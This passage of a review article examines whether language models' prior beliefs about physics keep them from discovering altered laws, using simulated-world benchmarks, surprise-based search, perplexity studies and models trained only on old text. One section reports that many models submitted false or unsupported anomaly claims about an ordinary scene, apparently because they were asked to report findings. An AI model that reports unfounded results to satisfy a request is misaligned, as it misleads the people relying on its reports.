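The best evidence that the prior isn't the main obstacle comes from runs with guidance. Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the room might contain laws beyond ordinary physics, asked it to find them and gave it a clue about the scene. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6% (12 of 42 runs), and it needed fewer turns. If confidence in ordinary physics had been the main problem, the warning should have removed much of the problem, but GPT-6 Astra still failed in over 70% of runs. The increase is only five runs, so chance may account for some of it. GPT-6 Astra was also given the task, the warning and the clue together, so the experiment can't show which of them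 helped.

Experimental skill seems to matter at least as much. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell to 4.8% when it could not build devices. It also made no discoveries in three harder scenes, where its reports were well supported but incomplete. In one of these, it found that two balls repelled each other but missed the rule that paused the repulsion.

As mentioned earlier, 36.1% of reports contained false or unsupported claims about the normal scene. These reports came from seven of the twelve models, and included all three from GLM-5.3 and all three from Kimi K3, but none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. One of DeepSeek's models concluded that a grey tile had lower friction because a ball travelled further on it, although the ball was already moving when the model pushed it. A near-dogmatic belief in ordinary physics should make false anomalies rare, so these seven models don't seem to have one in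 this setting. The request to report what they had learned may have encouraged them to find something.

LongChang shows that models often fail to turn a strange observation into an established law, but it doesn't measure how much their priors contribute to these failures. To measure this, researchers would need pairs of scenes that are equally hard to work out, with only one scene in each pair breaking ordinary physics.

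### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

An agent can also run the right experiment, record the result and then never use it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this in eight scientific domains, with tasks ranging from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a simulated chemistry laboratory. They ran agents more than 25,000 times to measure performance and analysed the reasoning in 626 of the traces, the written records of what an agent thought and did. A language model labelled the steps of each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer, then marked how they connected.

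The agent collected evidence that it never used in 68% of traces. It revised a hypothesis in response to contradicting evidence in 26%, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%. The lack of independent tests is especially worrying for anomalies, because such tests distinguish a discovery from a faulty instrument.

A trace counts toward the 68% if the agent leaves even one result unused, so the share of results that go unused could be much lower. If an agent fails to use each result 5% of the time, a trace with 20 results has a 64% chance of containing at least one unused result. This may be why the best-performing model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, appears worse on this measure than GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives the percentage of traces with each pattern.

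| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |

The 26% isn't a success rate either, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. Unresolved contradictions are a closer measure of ignored anomalies, and they appeared in about a quarter of the traces from two of the models.

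Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under test, labelled the traces. Three experts reviewed its work on 25 of them and agreed with 95.7% of the labels. But it was told to leave out any connection it was uncertain about, and every missing connection makes a piece of evidence look unused. The tested version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, so the agents available in late 2026 may do considerably better.

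None of the tasks required an agent to give up established science, so the results are evidence of careless habits, which would make an agent miss an anomaly even if its priors were reasonable. Better instructions may not be enough to change those habits. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs, but this didn't help in tasks that required testing hypotheses. The agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

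### Rewarding surprise

Developers can also make a system search for anomalies by rewarding it for surprises. AutoDiscovery, which came up earlier, works this way. It tests its own hypotheses about a dataset and looks for changes in GPT-4o's pooled answers. Agarwal and colleagues measure the size of the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(posterior‖prior)

and count a surprise only if the average belief moves to the other side of 50%. The system then runs more tests on lines of inquiry that have produced surprises, while still trying some that it has neglected.

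Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, this method found 5 to 29% more surprises than other ways of searching. People with advanced science degrees were surprised by about 67% of the hypotheses they rated. The figure was 11% when the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model labelled surprising when asked directly. Changes in a model's belief appear to predict what will surprise people much better than asking the model directly.

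The rule is least sensitive when the model is most certain. In the earlier case of 30 answers before the test and 30 after, if 18 of the first answers were yes, the system counts a surprise only if at most 12 are yes afterwards. If all 30 were yes, all 30 must change to no. A result that contradicts an almost certain belief may therefore not count as a surprise, even if it changes nearly all the model's answers.

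The original system also asked for each prior as if it had discovered nothing so far, so it could count close variants of the same finding as surprises again and again. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, June 2026) corrected this by having the model read the 25 most similar earlier findings before stating its prior. This reduced the number of surprises by about 37.5%. Experts in neuroscience and social science judged that earlier findings were already informative about a smaller share of the supposed surprises, 25 to 30%.

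Rewarding only the surprises that remained did not produce more of them, so the researchers had to change how the system chose hypotheses. It now skips hypotheses if earlier findings have already substantially shifted the model's belief about them, prioritises those least like anything it has tested, and removes near-duplicates. Together these changes increased the number of remaining surprises by 30.6%.

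A search like this would be bad at confirming an anomaly. A second measurement of the superconducting compound tests nearly the same hypothesis as the first, so the system would probably discard it as a duplicate. But the learner needs a second, independent measurement to overcome a low prior. The researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look given stronger or conflicting evidence. A laboratory that used it would need a separate budget for replication.

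### Surprise in the text of papers

Another approach is to measure how improbable a model finds a scientific paper. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of N words, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words))

so a text that the model predicts well has a low perplexity. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated it for the abstracts of more than two million papers. They used five open models and chose papers published just after each model's training data ended, so that the models couldn't have memorised them.

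Papers named in lists of the year's scientific breakthroughs had higher perplexity on average. Reviewers of high-perplexity papers were less certain and disagreed more. The papers with the highest perplexity were more common than usual among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work, and they received fewer citations in the short term. In the humanities, by contrast, the work with the lowest perplexity was the most celebrated.

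High perplexity is therefore a sign that a paper is risky, but only a weak sign that it is good. Among 8,005 conference papers, the correlation between perplexity and reviewers' average rating was as low as 0.03, which would account for about 0.1% of the variation in ratings. Perplexity does reflect more than style, since replacing words with synonyms changed a paper's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation.

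A paper with one astonishing result can still have unremarkable perplexity. Suppose a 200-word abstract reports zero resistance in otherwise ordinary language, and the model gives the key word a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten. If the other words are equally predictable in both cases, perplexity rises by only about 6%. An abstract with mildly unusual vocabulary throughout could easily score higher.

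### The prior inside the detector

All these detectors look for data that violate the model's own expectations. Whether a strong prior makes them worse depends on what they measure. In the earlier example, a working instrument gives a false zero one time in 50. Under the accepted theory, a zero reading then has a surprise of −log(1/50), or 3.9 nats, however low a probability the model gives to a new effect. A detector based on the improbability of the data will flag the reading even if the model assigns a probability near 1 to the reading being an error.

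A detector based on changes in a model's belief may miss an anomaly, because its signal is weakest when the prior against a real effect is strongest. That is also when a laboratory most needs the detector. For example, a reading that raises the probability of a real effect from 0.1% to almost 5% when the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 would raise it from 0.0001% to only 0.005% when the odds are 1 to a million. The second change is too small to detect by asking the model 30 times.

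Flagging every improbable reading also creates work, because someone has to check the false alarms. In 10,000 ordinary measurements, an instrument with this error rate would produce about 200 false zeros. Neither kind of detector can help if the system misreads the data, as the models may have done with the four-stripe logo, because the system then calculates the probability of something that didn't happen.

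A second observer with different expectations could catch some of what the first misses. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues argue that newcomers to an organisation notice errors because they are unsure about things everyone else has stopped checking. But a second language model may be a poor substitute for a newcomer. The five models that Zhang and Evans used ranked papers in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.93, so a second model trained on similar text would probably rate much the same things as surprising.

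## Finding laws in simulated worlds that break known physics

If a language model is given measurements of planets and answers that gravity weakens with the square of distance, nobody can tell whether it worked out the law from the data or remembered it. Researchers therefore build altered-physics worlds, which are simulations whose laws differ from real ones. If gravity in the simulation weakens with distance to the power 1.5, a model that reports 1.5 must have used the data, and one that reports 2 has probably relied on memory.

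Success in such a world is easy to interpret, but failure has at least three possible causes. The model may have stuck with the familiar law, it may have run experiments that couldn't distinguish the familiar law from the new one, or the new law may be so hard to find that a learner with no expectations would have missed it too. Any of these could explain the low discovery rates in LongChang.

The evidence available in these worlds is often very strong. Suppose a model measures the force at distances of 1 and 10, with a 5% error each time. Under the familiar law the force falls by a factor of 100, and under the altered one by a factor of about 32. The difference is 16 times the standard error, so the two readings favour the altered law by about 10⁵⁷ to 1, which would overcome prior odds of 10²⁰ to 1 against it. A model that fails here therefore either never considered the altered law, never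 made the measurements, or misread the results. A strong prior can contribute to each of these mistakes, but so can ordinary lack of skill.

### Hiding what a model knows

*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, kept real physics and varied how much the model was told about each problem. It turned 97 physics problems into small simulations. The model sets the inputs, such as a mass or an energy, receives the output, and has up to 100 experiments to find the equation that connects them. At the first level, it is given a description of the situation, an explanation of each variable and the usual symbols. Later levels remove these one at a time, until only labels such as "var_1" remain. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

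| Model | Everything shown | Description hidden | Explanations also hidden | Symbols also hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 49 | 36 | 31 |
| o4-mini | 63 | 41 | 32 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 21 | 22 | 12 |

Prior knowledge helped these 2025 models. Gemini solved about half as many problems without it, and its successful runs took 21 experiments on average instead of 11. On problems with ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only when they had the full description. Part of the drop occurs because a model with the full description can derive many of the equations from theory without experimenting.

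Knowledge also helped models choose experiments. In one problem, light pushes a moving mirror, and the model has to predict the mirror's final speed. Without the description, Gemini chose energies that were far too small for the mirror's mass, so the final speed always seemed to equal the initial speed, and Gemini kept returning to the false hypothesis that the two are always equal. According to the correct formula, a one-kilogram mirror at rest needs about 9 × 10¹⁴ joules to reach 2% of the speed of light, and a thousand joules would have no visible effect. The models solved this problem only when they had the description.

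The opposite happened in a problem about a charge and a rotating tube. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini solved it only after the researchers hid both the description and the explanations. Chen and colleagues attribute this to preconceptions about the physical quantities, which influenced the models' choice of experiments. The percentages come from a single attempt at each problem, so a few reversals like this could be luck, but that is less likely when two models reverse on the same problem. Claude's equations also fitted its own measurements worse when it had more background information, as if it relied more on what it had read than on its data.

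PhysGym therefore shows that correct prior knowledge helps on average but occasionally does harm. Every simulation obeys real physics, so PhysGym can't show what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

### Changing a familiar law

NewtonBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2025, tests models on altered physical laws. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to 1.5. According to *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and the strongest models solved about 30% of the complex ones. Very slight noise in the measurements cut performance by half.

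The effect of noise suggests that a strong prior isn't the main problem. In the two-measurement example, a 5% error still left overwhelming evidence against the inverse-square law. Models that lose half their successes to slight noise are probably bad at fitting imperfect data, although the evidence may be less decisive in a complex task. Looking at the wrong answers would help to settle this, because more of them should be the familiar law if noise makes models fall back on their priors, while they should be of many kinds if models just handle noise badly.

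Wiemann and colleagues object that NewtonBench keeps each law in its familiar family and changes only its parameters. A new exponent is near the bottom of the novelty scale used earlier. A model can find it by fitting a curve, without needing to think of an unfamiliar kind of object or force.

### Hidden particles and forces that reverse

Wiemann and colleagues made larger changes in DiscoverPhysics, published in May 2026. Their 22 worlds include one with invisible particles, one with an extra dimension and one where a force periodically switches between attraction and repulsion. An agent places particles, chooses when to measure them and receives noisy readings of their positions and velocities. After up to 16 rounds, it submits an explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. The agent passes if the program's predictions are accurate and a language model using a human-written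 marking guide gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. None of the other nine models passed more than 5% on a single attempt.

The two leading models did better with experiments they had chosen than with randomly placed particles, so experimental design matters. Opus kept improving as it was allowed more rounds of experiments, up to 16. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds, though its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues interpret GPT-5.5's pattern as a tendency to settle on a law early and then refine its parameters. The misspecification theorems describe a similar outcome, in which more data lead a learner to the closest law on its list even though the true law is missing. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, GPT-5.5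 once ran four fits in a row that all left about the same large error, and still didn't try another kind of law.

To find out why runs failed, Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 read the records of 50 runs on the 11 public worlds. In each run, one of the two leading models had predicted badly. Opus 4.7 assigned each run one main cause of failure.

| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
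|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Experiments couldn't distinguish rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Calculation failed when particles came close together | 2 | 8 |
| Program didn't match the explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warning signs from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped at the wrong time, usually too early | 3 | 0 |

Four runs failed as we would expect if strong priors kept a model from recognising new physics. In the world with invisible particles, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In two runs in the world with three kinds of particle, the model worked out that the particles had different strengths, then discarded this finding as overfitting.

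The 15 runs that never considered the right kind of law are harder to interpret. No run in the invisible-particle world proposed hidden sources, even though unseen mass is a standard idea in astronomy and the models must have read about it many times. They may have firmly expected the listed particles to be the only ones, or they may not have searched widely enough. At least 21 of the 50 failures had more to do with experiments or calculation than with belief. These counts are rough, because Opus judged the runs, including its own, and many failures had several causes.

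One of the worlds has an ordinary inverse-square force, so it can serve as a control. The two leading models did worse there than some weaker ones. Four of five GPT-5.5 runs identified the correct force but failed the prediction test because their programs couldn't handle a particle that passed straight through the centre. Rejection of unfamiliar physics can't explain failures in this world, because its physics is familiar.

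Two Opus runs in the world with the reversing force show how much can depend on the first experiments. One run measured the particles over long periods, noticed that their velocities oscillated, and found the law. The other guessed an ordinary constant force from its early data and then measured over shorter and shorter periods. The force has a cycle of four time units, so over the first tenth of a unit it changes by only about 1%, much less than the noise. Each new result agreed with the guess, and the run ended up confident in the wrong law. Both runs used the same model, so they presumably started with the same prior.

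The instructions also weaken the prior before any experiment. Every session begins with a warning that the laws of physics "may differ from those in our own". If a model would normally give altered physics odds of 1 to a million and takes the warning to mean an even chance, the warning has the same effect as six independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. The laboratory with the zero-resistance reading gets no such warning. DiscoverPhysics is therefore a good test of whether a model can find a strange law once it expects one, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would suspect one without a warning.

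### Adding to a published formula

SciLaws-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in September 2026, tests more directly whether familiarity hinders discovery. They chose 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. For each, they changed the structure of a published formula, for example by adding a term for the energy that earthquake waves lose in rock. They then fitted the new formula to real data and used it to run a simulator. The agent gets the names and meanings of the variables, queries the simulator and tries to recover the hidden formula.

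The SciLaws-Bench instructions don't mention that the law differs from the published one. They ask for a "physically reasonable" formula, which may favour a familiar answer. SciLaws-Bench therefore does less than DiscoverPhysics to counter the model's prior.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models knew each published formula. They described the variables without giving data and asked each model for the standard formula five times, counting it as recalled if at least three answers matched. All fourteen models recalled the formula in 11 problems, and none did in 46. The first two rows of the table give average success rates in the main test, and the third follows from them.

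| | Formula recalled by all models | Formula recalled by none |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered at least the published form | 92% | 61% |
| Recovered the whole altered law | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Recovered the whole law, among runs that recovered the published form | 13–14% | 20–21% |

Familiarity made the known part much easier to find but gave no advantage in finding the whole law. Runs that found the known part were less likely to find the rest when the formula was famous. The model may stop looking once it recognises something. Alternatively, only strong runs may find the known part on unfamiliar problems, and those runs would be better at finding the rest too. The averages can't separate these explanations.

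The problem based on the Beer–Lambert law is the most striking case. According to this law, the amount of light that a solution absorbs is proportional to its concentration and to the length of the light's path:

A = εcl

Here A is the absorbance, c the concentration, l the path length and ε a constant for the substance. All fourteen models had recalled this formula without data and also recovered it from the simulator, but none found the whole altered law.

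Huang and colleagues don't print the altered law, but an invented one shows how a model could miss it. Suppose the real relation is

A = εcl / (1 + 0.1c)

The simulated law gives values only 5% below the Beer–Lambert law at a concentration of 0.5, but a third below it at a concentration of 5. A model that measures mostly weak solutions will get a nearly straight line, take it for the Beer–Lambert law and stop measuring. Its prior would then have done harm by making further measurements seem unnecessary.

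Noise could also hide the extra term. The simulators can add noise with a standard deviation up to about a third of the signal's. At that level, if the new term accounts for 1% of the signal's variance, each measurement adds about 0.045 to the log odds in favour of the altered law. An ideal learner then needs about 150 measurements to overcome prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and about 310 to overcome odds of 1 to a million. The smallest allowance in the benchmark is 300 measurements, so in such a problem the strength of the prior would decide the result, unlike in the example with two measurements of gravity.

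To help identify the cause, researchers could show each model the correct law alongside the one it submitted and ask which fits its own measurements better. If it chose the correct law, its problem was in generating that law. If it still chose Beer–Lambert, they could calculate the likelihood ratio of the two laws from its measurements. A high ratio in favour of the correct law would point to an overly strong prior or bad calculation, and a ratio near 1 would point to weak experiments.

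Two other problems show that models can get past a first guess, but sometimes fail to use what they find. In one, GPT-5.5 had to find how strongly different crystals bend light of different wavelengths. It tried several standard formulas, saw the remaining errors, added a term for long wavelengths and recovered the whole law. In the other, on the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1958, it fitted the correct kind of exponential curve but then submitted a quadratic. It had both the data and the right hypothesis, so weak experiments or a missing idea can't explain that failure.

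GPT-6 recovered the whole law in 42% of problems, and in 39% of those where no model could recall the published formula. It recalled about as many formulas as GPT-5.5 (34% against 35%), but its average score for recovering structure was 14 points higher. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44%, and had almost the same structure score as GPT-5.5. Recall therefore explains little of the difference between these models, and newer models can get much better at finding unfamiliar structure without remembering less. A language model graded the answers, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement. It agreed exactly with human experts on two thirds of a sample and was within one level of them on nearly all the rest.

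In a second test, Huang and colleagues gave models real data and asked for a formula that predicts better than the best published one. Models succeeded in 12% of cases where all of them could recall the published formula and in 36% of cases where none could. The models may have anchored on the formulas they remembered, but the gap could also arise because formulas often become famous for being hard to improve.

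### Worlds described in plain language

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (July 2026), Zhang gave models ten or twelve everyday observations from an unfamiliar world and asked them to infer its rules, restate them precisely and use them to make predictions. The models ran no experiments, so bad experimental design can't explain a failure. Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in three worlds.

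In the first world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv). A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends. Six of the 15 trials passed. In four of its five trials, Gemini gave the ordinary law, F = ma, despite observations that contradict it. This is better evidence of a strong prior than a low score alone, because the wrong answer was the familiar one. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials and failed three of them only because its lists of rules were repetitive or badly organised. If Zhang had scored only the physics, nine trials would have passed.

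The second world follows Aristotle, who held that heavy things naturally move down, fire naturally moves up, and a pushed object stops when the pushing ends. These ideas appear often in the models' training text, usually described as wrong. Again, six of 15 trials passed, including four of GPT-5.5's five. Claude once predicted how a feather would fall in a chamber with no air, although Aristotle's physics rules out empty space.

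These failures are weaker evidence of resistance to data. Many of the observations, such as a cart that slows down after its pusher lets go, also occur in the real world, where friction explains them. Such observations are about equally likely under Aristotle's physics and Newton's, so a learner that prefers Newton's is reasoning correctly. Zhang also banned words such as "friction" and "inertia" and counted them as errors even when a model used them to reject an idea. A trial could therefore fail because of the model's wording, and the model can infer from the ban that ordinary physics isn't the expected answer.

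In the third world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup and the speed of a spinning top. No trial passed. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The typical mistake was to assume that energy shrinks by 1% per second and to calculate the other quantities from it. The energy of a swinging pendulum is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so on this assumption a 10 cm swing would shrink to about 6.1 cm after 100 seconds. The right answer in this world is 3.7 cm.

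The models accepted that everything decays, but then used an ordinary relation to calculate how much. A laboratory agent could make the same mistake by accepting a new effect and analysing it with formulas that assume the effect is absent. The score of zero exaggerates the problem, though, because a trial counted as correct only if every prediction was right. If each numerical prediction has a 62% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four in a trial will be right only about 15% of the time.

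None of the three worlds obeys ordinary physics, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difficulty comes from the format. A fourth world with Newton's laws, the same plain descriptions and a similar list of banned words would serve as a control. If models passed it easily, their failures in the other three would be much stronger evidence that learned physics was interfering.

### Separating a strong prior from a hard problem

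The best test would combine two of these designs. PhysGym hides what the variables mean but keeps real laws, while SciLaws-Bench alters the laws but always shows what the variables mean. Researchers could run the same simulators with real and altered laws that are equally complicated, testing each with the variables' meanings shown and hidden. Suppose the success rates were as follows.

| | Familiar law | Altered law |
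|---|---|---|
| Meanings shown | 80% | 20% |
| Meanings hidden | 45% | 35% |

In this invented example, hiding the meanings lowers success from 80% to 45% when the law is familiar and raises it from 20% to 35% when the law is altered. The altered laws are somewhat harder even with the meanings hidden, but most of the gap between 80% and 20% comes from knowledge that helps with familiar laws and misleads with altered ones. If the altered laws were simply too difficult, hiding the meanings would not raise success on them. The 15-point rise might understate the harm, because the meanings also give useful hints about an altered law, such as which variables are likely to matter.

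An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% requires about 135 runs in each condition. That is slightly more than one run on each of SciLaws-Bench's 118 problems, and far more than the 15 trials in each of Zhang's worlds.

Researchers should also test the warning that physics may differ on its own, without the clue and instructions that accompanied it in LongChang. If the warning alone made the model much better at finding altered laws, with the same experiments available, then the model was evidently able to find them and had been held back by not expecting them. A small improvement would point to the laws being hard to find or the model being poor at experiments, provided the model believed the warning.

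## Models trained on old text, or without human text

Researchers can also change what the model has read instead of changing the laws of physics. A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. If it arrives at a theory that scientists found later, it can't have copied the theory, provided no later text got into its training data. Other researchers use no human text and have a system learn from games or measurements. If human writing makes new ideas hard for a model to find or accept, systems trained without it should do better.

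### A model that stops at 1911

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he made the proposal at a summit in New Delhi as a test for artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science that week, transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he said that today's systems clearly couldn't do it and that success was still a few years away.

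Much of the material for general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, two years later, the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. They had looked without success for a planet, Vulcan, that might cause the extra turning, and they still couldn't explain it.

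Hassabis's test therefore mainly measures whether a model can propose a new concept. A model that fails might still accept general relativity immediately if somebody explained it. To measure resistance to evidence, researchers could explain both theories to a vintage model and ask for its odds on each before and after showing it the figure for Mercury, which general relativity predicts without any adjustable constant.

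In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who also works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models will fail to propose new explanations. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which derives a rule from many cases, and abduction, which produces a new explanatory hypothesis. Einstein had far too few observations for induction, and he couldn't deduce his assumptions because his deductions started from them. Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly do the deductions if given those assumptions, but he considers it structurally incapable of the abductive jump to them. He suggests that AI needs a physically consistent model of the world, built from more than text.

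The history supports him on the shortage of data, but it doesn't establish that a language model can't make the jump. Such a model gives some probability to every text, including a statement of Einstein's axioms. We would need an experiment to find out how rarely it would write that statement and whether it would recognise its value.

Disguising a famous episode would be cheaper than training a new model, but a modern model may still recognise it. The model in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did no better than guessing overall once the researchers changed the names. Yet it chose Einstein's account over Lorentz's, which kept the ether, in all 12 trials, compared with 6 of 12 for quasicrystals and 5 of 12 for dark energy. Einstein's account may be easier to judge on its merits, but it is also among the most retold stories in physics, so the model may have recognised its outline.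 Testing a model trained without any text about relativity would rule out that second explanation.

### GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to Hassabis's test with an earlier cutoff date and a small model. His project, Machina Mirabilis, produced GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion weights and learned from text written before 1900. Hla then trained it to follow instructions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that modern language models freely wrote the example answers for this stage. Hla also used reinforcement learning on contradictions in physics, then described observations behind quantum theory and relativity to the model and asked it to explain them.

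One of these was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature*. That is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light carries its energy in packets, now called photons. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which led towards general relativity. Most of the attempts failed. The model produced plausible language about physics, but 张 concludes that it was usually imitating old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

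The remark about pulses is less impressive than it sounds. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and physics books discussed his theory throughout the nineteenth century, so GPT-1900 could have put the phrase together from its reading. The new part of Einstein's proposal was the amount of energy in each packet,

E = hf

where f is the frequency of the light and h is Planck's constant. If an electron needs energy W to escape from the metal, the fastest electrons leave with energy

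K = hf − W

Brighter light releases more electrons but not faster ones, while bluer light releases faster ones. A model that derived this relation would have shown far more than one that only mentioned pulses.

Choosing the best answer from many also makes a model look better than it is. If a model with no insight wrote something this suggestive once in 50 answers, a researcher who read 200 answers would expect to find about four like it.

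The questions also helped GPT-1900. Physics in 1900 had many unexplained observations, and Hla could pick the ones that turned out to matter because he knew what happened next. GPT-1900 therefore didn't have to identify an anomaly or select it as worth attention. The elevator question gave it part of the explanation as well, because the elevator was Einstein's own first step.

Modern knowledge can also enter through the reward. If a modern model grades the answers during reinforcement learning, it may score an answer higher because a phrase in it sounds like quantum theory. A vintage model could then learn to sound modern without training on any modern text.

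The failures are just as hard to interpret, because GPT-1900 is weak at almost everything. Luo and colleagues compared it with their own TypewriterLM, trained on text up to 1913; talkie, a larger model trained on text up to the end of 1930; and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. The table shows the percentage of school science questions each model answered correctly, and the percentage of events before its cutoff that it could date and describe correctly. The science scores are for the models before instruction training, and the event scores are for the instruction-trained versions.

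| Model | Weights | Text up to | Easier science | Harder science | Earlier events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 5.6 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 6.2 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | not tested |

Guessing gives about 25% on the science questions, so GPT-1900's answers to the harder ones were no better than guesses. Unfamiliar language explains a little of this poor result. When the researchers rewrote a test of everyday common sense in 1800s prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. But a model that can't answer school science questions would almost certainly fail to derive relativity, with or without a prior favouring Newtonian physics.

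### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It was the largest vintage model they knew of when they released it in April 2026.

They measured how strange the later world looked to it by using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The measure is

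surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

where a byte is roughly one character. A rise of 0.1 in this figure makes a description of 100 bytes about 1,000 times less probable. Surprise increased after the cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues repeated the measurement with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprise rose around the cutoff for the vintage models, but for a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed roughly flat and fell slightly for recent decades. This makes it unlikely that the rise occurred because later events are harder for any model to predict.

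This measure is a poor guide to whether talkie would resist new evidence. A description can be improbable just because it contains a name or a word that didn't exist in 1930. A learner can also find a report very surprising and still accept it once there is good evidence.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. On average, talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests. About half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers. They suspect that poor scans explain part of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as useful for training as text transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

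A programming test examines more directly whether a model can use an idea that its training text lacked. Levine and colleagues gave several pairs of vintage and modern models a few examples in the programming language Python, then allowed each model 100 attempts at new problems. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but they improved slowly and steadily with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. One vintage model was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Its training text presumably included material on ciphers, and the model applied this to a notation invented decades after its cutoff.

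Vintage models do much worse when they are given a new word without an explanation. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a nineteenth-century model that answered a question about computers by describing an enlarged lung. The model seems to have moved from calculation to statistics, then to statistics of death and disease. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a Classical Chinese model explained the internet in the language of Qing officials setting manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin through the rules for ritual jade. These answers resemble the animist reasoning that Silver and Sutton imagine, but the models had only old meanings to rely on, because nobody gave them any evidence about computers or the internet. A fairer test would be to describe what a computer does and then check whether the model still describes a lung.

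Size is still a problem for newer vintage models. TypewriterLM, which appeared in June 2026, is smaller than talkie. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents another Classical Chinese model with a fixed knowledge cutoff. Levine and colleagues planned a model for the summer of 2026 at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They estimate that well over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, which should be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than those of late 2026.

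### Leaked text and small models

If a vintage model produced general relativity, sceptics would suspect leakage, meaning that text from after the cutoff had entered the training data. An earlier version of talkie clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The released version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through a misdated book or a modern introduction to an old one.

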